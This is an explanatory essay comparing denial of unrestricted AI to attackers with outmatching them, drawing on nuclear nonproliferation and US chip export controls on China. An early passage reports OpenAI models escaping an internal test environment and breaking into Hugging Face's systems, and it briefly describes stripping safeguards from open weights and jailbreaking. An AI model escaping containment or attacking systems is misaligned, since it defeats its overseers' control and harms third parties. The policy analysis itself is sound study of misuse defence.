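# Denying attackers unrestricted AI versus outmatching them in capability

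## The two strategies and why timing decides between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find flaws in software, write working attack code and help with laboratory biology. Most companies that build them train them to refuse such help when a user seems to want it for a crime. Some systems have no such limits, and there are two broad strategies for protecting people from attackers who would use them. Denial means keeping attackers from building or obtaining unrestricted AI above some level of capability. Outmatching means defeating attackers who already have unrestricted AI, through stronger AI, better defences or both. The choice between them depends largely on how long denial can work and how long defenders need to prepare.

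### What makes an AI unrestricted

An AI system is unrestricted if it will do harmful work for its user because nobody built in safety limits, someone removed them, or they do not apply. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes several routes to such a system. The French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and enough chips can run and alter it, and a small team can often strip out its safeguards cheaply. A few safeguards are harder to remove, including "unlearning", which takes dangerous knowledge out of the model. Limits may also not apply when the model's owner is the one using it. A state agency, for example, can run its own system with the filters switched off.

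Much therefore depends on who holds the weights. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw access. Some users "jailbreak" closed models by wording requests so that the model ignores its limits, but a developer who notices can close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Thieves can end a developer's control over a closed model by copying its weights, and competitors can gain some of its ability through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

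### Why the choice arises

A restricted AI may lose to an unrestricted one. In July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and its staff wanted to use AI to read the attack logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that they first tried leading commercial models. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacker "was bound by no usage policy", the company said in a line quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

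The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal test environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That makes the episode an odd example of misuse, but the defenders would have had the same difficulty with any attacker. The limits slowed Hugging Face but did not defeat it. Any attacker could also have downloaded the model that got its staff out of trouble, so a policy that kept such models off the internet would have denied them to defenders as well as attackers.

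The owner of a restricted AI can try to keep attackers from getting an unrestricted one, or find some other advantage over it. That advantage might be a more capable model, more chips to run copies of it, a head start, or defences that need no AI. Differential access tries to create such an advantage by giving vetted defenders stronger AI than everyone else, or giving it to them earlier. It does not entirely remove the disadvantage of using a restricted AI. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on the defenders' tier of OpenAI's access programme still leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

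### The case for denial

The fullest recent argument for denial is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. Its plan has three pillars. Two of them, deterrence and competitiveness, concern rivalry between great powers. The third, nonproliferation, concerns "rogue actors", the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states, which might use AI to engineer a pathogen or hack critical infrastructure. Great powers compete over most things, but they all have an interest in keeping such tools from terrorists. Each of the nonproliferation pillar's three levers copies an existing control on weapons of mass destruction.

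- **Compute security** treats advanced AI chips as governments treat fissile material. ("Compute" is the field's word for processing power.) States would monitor shipments, keep inventories of chips, warn allies about suspicious orders and check that owners really do decommission obsolete ones. An update to a chip's built-in software could make it report its location.
- **Information security** protects the weights of the most capable models, much as states protect other sensitive information. It covers flaws in developers' computer systems as well as insiders who might leak weights out of conviction. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider security that would hold against a superpower implausible, and they aim at lesser thieves.
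- **AI security**, which other writers usually call safeguards, resembles the screening by which companies that make DNA to order refuse requests for known pathogens. Developers would train models to refuse harmful requests, detect malicious use and verify who their customers are.

Compute security hinders attackers who want to train a model, information security hinders those who want to steal one, and safeguards hinder those who want to use one through the developer's own service. If a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, information security and safeguards no longer stop attackers from using it. Compute security then has to stop people from running the model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

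Hendrycks and colleagues argue against simply relying on better defences because the attacker often has the advantage in the fields that worry them most. In biology, for example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If this holds in general, giving everyone the same AI makes everyone less safe.

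### Toner's reply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts nearly all the premises of the argument for strict nonproliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that societies cannot currently stop them reliably. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict nonproliferation regime can manage the danger. She thinks such a regime would fail and would damage freedom in the process.

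Her argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target applies only to the most capable and costly systems of the day. A fixed-capability target restricts a particular level of ability, such as expert hacking, however cheap it becomes. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target, because a model that could help a novice attack the power grid when it was the best in the world can still do so three years later, when much better models exist.

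The cost of the frontier keeps rising while the cost of any fixed level falls, and the model in Pilz and colleagues explains how both can be true. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars in roughly this form:

p = g(h(i))

Here h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while g converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. As both improve, the same money buys more performance. This is called the performance effect, and it helps keep the biggest spenders in front because they benefit as much as anyone. A given level of performance also costs less, so more people can afford it. This is called the access effect, and it works against anyone trying to deny attackers a fixed level of capability.

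The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a fixed result about thirteenfold in two years. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 million in two years and about $600,000 in four. Rates from image recognition are only a rough guide to language models, though the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a tenth of the original cost. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 29 organisations that had already trained models using more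 computation than GPT-3.

Toner illustrates the consequence by imagining a history in which a small nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. Inspectors could at first watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. In AI, she writes, something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues likewise conclude that restrictions on an absolute level of capability would reach ever smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens, while restrictions on relative performance may stay feasible for longer.

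The three levers still have uses, and Toner does not claim otherwise. She objects to using them on the wrong targets. Export controls on chips, for example, cannot stop someone from setting up eight processors in a basement, but they might well limit how many countries can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using the delay that already exists instead of trying to deny access indefinitely. She calls this delay the adaptation buffer, the period between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its wide availability, in which people can prepare defences. The buffer begins once the capability can be clearly foreseen, which may be before any model has it. For example, when OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that capability had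 already begun.

There are two ways to lengthen this period. Limited nonproliferation delays its end, for instance when companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents appear months or years later. Better forecasting makes it start earlier, so Toner welcomes trials in which developers measure how much their models help people with dangerous tasks.

The measures people take in that time need not involve AI. Toner's list includes teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about coming attacks, building new cyberdefence tools with the best available models, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and working on vaccines that cover many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch and says she is an expert in neither cybersecurity nor biosecurity. Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. If a criminal uses AI to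 write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, for example, the company can make staff names and contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to spot the emails and restrict who may open sensitive files (defence), and plant misleading documents so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy).

Some people conclude from the same race between models that the frontier may be the right thing to control after all. If the frontier always stays ahead, defenders can use the newest models to beat attacks made with older ones. Toner thinks this defense can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of using the buffer well.

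She concedes that if AI advances very fast, several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and she is not optimistic about that scenario. A buffer may be too short even for a single threat, because researchers might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the operators of critical infrastructure might prove unable to change their practices. Her argument also excludes AI takeover, the danger that AI systems escape human control. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than people.

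The two sides are closer than the title of Toner's essay suggests. She reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to what she wants. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want denial to last, although they describe it as layers of protection and promise no airtight guarantee. Toner's cost argument is strong evidence that denying attackers a fixed capability will eventually stop working, but it does not show that defences will be ready by then. The argument that attackers have the advantage in biology gives a reason to want longer denial, without showing that anyone can achieve it.

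### The timing rule

Pilz and colleagues write that the success of measures against the spread of a harmful capability hinges on the time between its discovery by leading developers and its arrival in malicious or irresponsible hands. A little arithmetic makes the point usable. Suppose that attackers get a capability L months after defenders do, and that the defence against it takes A months to build and install. Exposure, the time during which attackers have the capability and the defence is not ready, is then

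exposure = A − L, or zero if A − L is negative.

L often equals the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. L is shorter if somebody steals the weights first. The table compares a six-month lead with a twelve-month lead, in which denial has added the extra six months.

| Time the defence takes (A) | Exposure when L = 6 | Exposure when L = 12 |
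|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | none |
| 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| No defence exists | no end | no end |

If the defence takes three months, a six-month lead is more than enough, and further denial adds no protection. If it takes 24 months, each extra month of denial removes a month of exposure, as does each month that defenders save. Where no defence exists, a longer lead only postpones exposure, so denial must last indefinitely, which Toner's cost argument makes doubtful.

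The rule assumes that attackers act at once and that defenders start work on the day they get the capability. Real attackers may need months to learn a new tool, which shortens exposure by the same amount. Defenders can start early if they trust a forecast, as Toner hopes. With A = 24 and L = 6, a six-month head start cuts exposure from 18 months to 12, as would six more months of denial. If the owners of water systems and hospitals ignore the warning for a year, exposure rises to 30 months.

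The rule also measures how long people are exposed, but not how much damage results. It treats eighteen months of better fraudulent emails the same as eighteen months of engineered pathogens, and it gives no credit for a half-finished defence, which in practice would stop some attacks. Capabilities also arrive in succession, so periods of exposure can overlap. Suppose a new capability appears every 12 months, each needs its own 24-month defence, and L = 6. The first leaves people exposed from month 6 to month 24 and the second from month 18 to month 36, so there is no safe interval after month 6.

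Denial can also slow the defence. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political effort from upgrading cyber infrastructure. Under the rule, a policy that adds six months to both L and A achieves nothing, and one that adds six months to L but eight to A makes matters worse. The filters that held up Hugging Face's investigators are a small example of denial slowing the defence.

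Disputes over particular models often depend on these two quantities. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, critics of open-weight models argued that an open-weight equivalent would appear before digital infrastructure was ready, in effect claiming that A exceeded L. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejected this argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, saying that it rested on too many unknowns and that the policies it inspired could weaken readiness further. By the end of October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) was writing in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise.

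### What each outcome asks of the defender's AI

Denial can reliably keep a capability from attackers, only delay them, or fail, and the result may depend on the attacker. For example, a lone criminal might never get a model that a small state obtains after two years and a superpower builds for itself.

If denial is reliable, the defender's AI never has to face an unrestricted rival of similar strength. It can keep strict limits, and its refusals cause only some inconvenience in legitimate work. The hard work falls to the people who track chips, guard weights and vet customers, and they have to keep it up until a defence exists. They must guard the weights of the defender's own AI most closely, since a copy would give the attacker what denial is meant to withhold.

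If denial only delays attackers, the AI has to help find and repair software flaws, design detection tools or speed up work on vaccines before L runs out. It can do this only if its developer lets it handle dangerous material for trusted people. If restrictions make the model turn those people away, A gets longer. Even an excellent model shortens only part of A, because somebody still has to install the repair in a hospital that cannot switch off its machines, or run the vaccine trial.

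Once denial has failed, defenders need AI that can withstand live attacks. Their models may manage this by being newer and stronger than the attackers' models. Pilz and colleagues note that this lead can disappear where a task has a performance ceiling, because better models then hardly do better and attackers catch up. Large developers could still run more copies, or faster ones, than an attacker can afford. In a field that favours the attacker, a lead in both quality and numbers may still not be enough. Pilz and colleagues name biotechnology as one such field, where the spread of capable models may pose an unacceptable risk. They advise governments to watch for such capabilities early and prepare ways to restrict them.

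## Nuclear nonproliferation: how well denial has worked for bombs

Governments have spent about eighty years trying to keep nuclear weapons from one another, and advocates of denial for AI often use that effort as a model. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, want states to guard AI chips as they guard fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people feared in the 1960s. Scholars disagree about how much denial contributed, and this matters for AI because some of the likely causes have no counterpart in AI.

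### The record since 1963

On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Only four countries had them then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. According to The American Presidency Project's online transcript, he was explaining why he was still working for a ban on nuclear tests. He was describing what he feared if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his figures and the actual number of nuclear-armed countries does not measure the success of any single policy.

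Nine states now have nuclear weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the original four (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) along with China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and estimates that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Some countries have given up their nuclear weapons or stopped before building any. South Africa secretly built six bombs and took them apart around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan did work that could have led to a bomb, then stopped.

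Pakistan and North Korea are the clearest failures of denial. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to the European company Urenco and took home designs for its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan built on those designs and now has about 170 warheads, according to the SIPRI estimate in The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*. Khan also sold the technology, and he admitted running a smuggling ring that supplied at least three nations, according to The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the centrifuge from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

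North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium from a reactor. It had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its arsenal grew from 50 warheads to 60 during 2025, and it has material for at least 30 more, according to SIPRI figures in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*.

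No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these failures have done far less harm than they might have. No country can reliably stop a large missile attack, so good defences don't explain this. Under the timing rule, this counts as having no defence, and denial has to last indefinitely. When denial fails, governments fall back on deterrence, the threat to strike back, which works only against an attacker whom the victim can identify and hurt. Deterrence may be weakening even between states. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says the outbreak of conflict between India and Pakistan has challenged its logic.

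### How the controls work

Controls begin with fissile material because, as Wood and colleagues explain, producing it is the hardest step in building a bomb. A country can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Only about seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If an enrichment plant starts with 1,000 atoms and loses no uranium-235, it has to remove about 988 other atoms to reach 60 per cent purity, but only about four more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. Inspectors therefore worry about stockpiles of uranium enriched well below weapons grade.

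The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a system of checks, called safeguards, to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Governments declare what they hold. Inspectors then weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the accounts with what they find. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that in one year inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states. Inspectors long concentrated on what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside its declared sites, and the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors look beyond what governments declare in countries that accept it.

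Supplier controls cover equipment and know-how. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules on what its members may sell and to whom. A. Q. Khan's smuggling ring got around such rules by ordering parts from workshops in several countries, including one in Malaysia.

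Security guarantees give a country less reason to want a bomb, while inspections and export rules make one harder to build. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the 1970s it used South Korea's dependence on that protection to make it drop a weapons programme. Ukraine's case is discouraging because Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders as it gave up its Soviet weapons, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

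Some governments have also used sabotage and force. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Such attacks can delay a programme by years, but they can also lead a government to continue it in secret. After the 1981 strike Iraq put much more effort into secret enrichment, which inspectors uncovered a decade later.

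### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Governments have tried nearly all these tools on Iran, and the use of force has disabled the inspections. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then went far past the limit. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA estimate in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations, partly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

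The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants and ended almost daily inspections of Iranian facilities. Iran had just declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

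The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the heaviest fighting lasted until April. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action there. By 13 November the agency still could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that he could not rule out diversion, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), published the same day, suggests Iran's membership of the treaty is now in question too.

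The bombing has probably delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon. In October Grossi said he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's report of 18 November 2026. But outsiders can no longer tell how long the delay will last. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent uranium remains at one site but cannot inspect it. That uranium needs so little further enrichment that even a small hidden plant could finish enriching it.

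Force may also have made inspections harder to restore. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says that the agency cannot demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes, and that Iran built its underground sites because of the threat of attack. His account is self-serving, but other governments with something to hide may well conclude that letting inspectors in is dangerous.

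The same dispute helped prevent agreement at the NPT's review conference in New York, where members assess the treaty. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus. He said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

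Conferences in 2015 and 2022 had also failed, and Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) writes that all three deadlocked over a single regional issue and draws the narrower lesson that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The treaty remains in force without a final document. Still, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators could not agree on the draft even after cutting any expression of concern about North Korea's weapons.

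### Whether controls or politics did the work

American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over why few countries have the bomb, according to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. The supply-side explanation is that few countries could get the means to make one, while the demand-side explanation is that most governments decided they were better off without it.

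*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines what countries did once they had the means to make centrifuges. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which many or most developing countries could now match, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Several of these countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, which suggests that lack of means was not the main thing holding countries back.

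Uranium enrichment plants became much smaller between 1945 and the 1960s. In 1945 the American plant at Oak Ridge covered forty-four acres, had employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, according to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

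National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) quotes a declassified study by the contractor Union Carbide, which concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. Time's *Atoms at Retail*, written before China had the bomb, warned that Mao, Castro or Nasser might soon have one, but of the three only Mao ever did.

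In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explains governments' restraint mainly by what they stood to lose. Many had close economic and security ties with the United States and faced no pressing threat that a bomb would address. Norms against the weapons also helped, and some governments were content to know that they could build one if they had to. The hard cases are isolated states such as North Korea, states such as Iran that believe they have made enemies of the superpowers, and states whose existence is at stake.

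Kemp would keep supplier controls because they still hinder the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. They can also add to the difficulties of a government that is bad at running a research programme, as Libya's was and perhaps Iraq's. Libya had money, a motive and Khan's centrifuges, but never came close to building a weapon.

His evidence is strong against the idea that technology controls can succeed alone, but it shows less about how much they contributed. By his own account, the technical barrier was real until it eroded in the 1970s and 1980s. Denial may therefore have provided about three decades in which the NPT came into force and the alliances that now restrain many countries took shape. Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is meant to work similarly, although with nuclear weapons people used the time to build political arrangements instead of physical defences.

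Supply also affects demand. A government is less likely to want a bomb if building one will take ten years and someone will probably notice. Slow programmes give other countries time to threaten or bargain, as the United States did with South Korea. Inspections can reassure a country that its neighbour is not building a bomb, which weakens its own reason to start. Politics was probably the main restraint on proliferation after the 1970s, but governments had time to use it because a bomb took so long to make.

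### What carries over to AI

Nuclear accounting works because stolen uranium is missing from the store it came from. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and no inspector could confirm that the last copy had been deleted. Chips are much more like uranium. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, cites the argument of Sastry and colleagues that computing power is detectable and quantifiable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that very few firms make the hardware. The United States already uses export controls to withhold chips from China.

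How useful a theft is depends on what the thief gets. Khan stole centrifuge designs, and nobody could take back the information once he had it. Pakistan still needed years to build the machines, get a plant working and turn uranium into a bomb. A model's weights are much closer to a finished product, and a thief needs only enough chips to run them.

Enrichment also became far cheaper, so falling cost separates AI from bombs less than people often suppose. The main difference is pace. The shift from Oak Ridge to the cafeteria-sized plant took about two decades, and the next breakthrough did not arrive on schedule. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, recounts that an American company abandoned the US laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. Physics also limits how little uranium a bomb can use. Toner imagined a bomb that needed less and less,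 but a real one still needs kilograms.

AI has so far had no such pauses. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation language models need for a given result halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. He also cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or by half every six months. These figures date from 2024, and Kembery warns that progress may reach unknown limits. But even if costs halved once a year, they would fall a thousandfold in a decade. Chip controls could then delay attackers who want to train a model of a given ability, but probably for much less time than denial delayed the centrifuge.

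The number and kind of attackers matter even more. About 190 governments had to decide whether to seek a bomb, and most had trade, allies and a reputation to protect. A criminal gang that uses AI for extortion has no alliance to lose, and its victims may never learn whom to retaliate against. If Kemp is right about why countries held back, the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons is weak evidence that denial would work against private attackers, because the strongest restraints do not apply to them. There is also no time to bargain with someone who can download a model in an afternoon.

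Political pressure could still work on the suppliers of AI models, as it did on South Korea, at least for a while. Few organisations can train a leading model, and those that publish weights are mostly companies that depend on governments, customers and investors. But a single company's refusal can undo the effort, because everyone can copy a model once it has been released, whereas North Korea's bomb did not give each of its neighbours one too.

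Kembery notes that leading AI developers rely on enormous data centres, which makes their models hard to hide. Treaty proposals modelled on nuclear agreements depend on this. Enrichment plants have become less visible than the comparison with AI usually assumes. Kemp considers secret centrifuge plants enormously difficult to detect, and the IAEA cannot find the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Enrichment can still leave physical traces, such as the uranium that inspectors found at undeclared Iranian sites. A data centre that trains a hacking model looks from outside like one that does ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would have to examine the computing itself.

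Smaller projects escape even that kind of inspection. Some laws apply extra scrutiny only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and Kembery points out that small models with dangerous abilities could fall below that threshold. A criminal who runs a downloaded copy on a few processors looks much like any other owner of a powerful computer.

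## Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips used to train and run advanced AI. This is the largest attempt so far to deny anyone AI capability. It tests the compute security that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, although against a far stronger opponent than the terrorists and small states they have in mind. The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only about six months.

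### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, says the controls restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, therefore covered both finished chips and the machines that make them.

That rule covered chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, scores nearly 16,000. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

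Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with similar arithmetic power but slower connections between chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance relative to chip size, which covered both models. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. Its memory made it well suited to inference, the work of running a finished model for users, and Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million.

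In December 2024, the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor and that Chinese chipmakers need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the country's chip industry. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check more carefully whose designs they were making.

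The policy then reversed several times. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it allowed them again. By then Beijing did not want the chips and restricted their import. In December President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, and an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, where the government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

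Few H200s have reached mainland China. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each by November, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

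Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of these licensed chips for the quarter to 25 October. If that covered all 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong figure, each would have sold for $4,000, a fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the 600,000 is too high. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, and did not explain why.

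Two days later a rule took effect on renting chips abroad, which Chinese companies had been doing on a huge scale. It also scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removed an export control on model weights.

### Four ways around the controls

Chinese companies have stockpiled chips before each ban, smuggled them, rented them in other countries and bought Chinese ones. Analysts compare these four sources in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by an H100's. The unit undervalues chips like the H20, whose strength is memory. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds them up as follows.

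| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 2.8 million, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, but claims only to have the right order of magnitude. A colleague who estimated it from what training and using Chinese models requires got nearly the same number.

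**Stockpiling** worked because Chinese companies had time between export rules to buy what the next rule would ban. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also stockpiled parts. When engineers took apart its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors made by TSMC of Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026.

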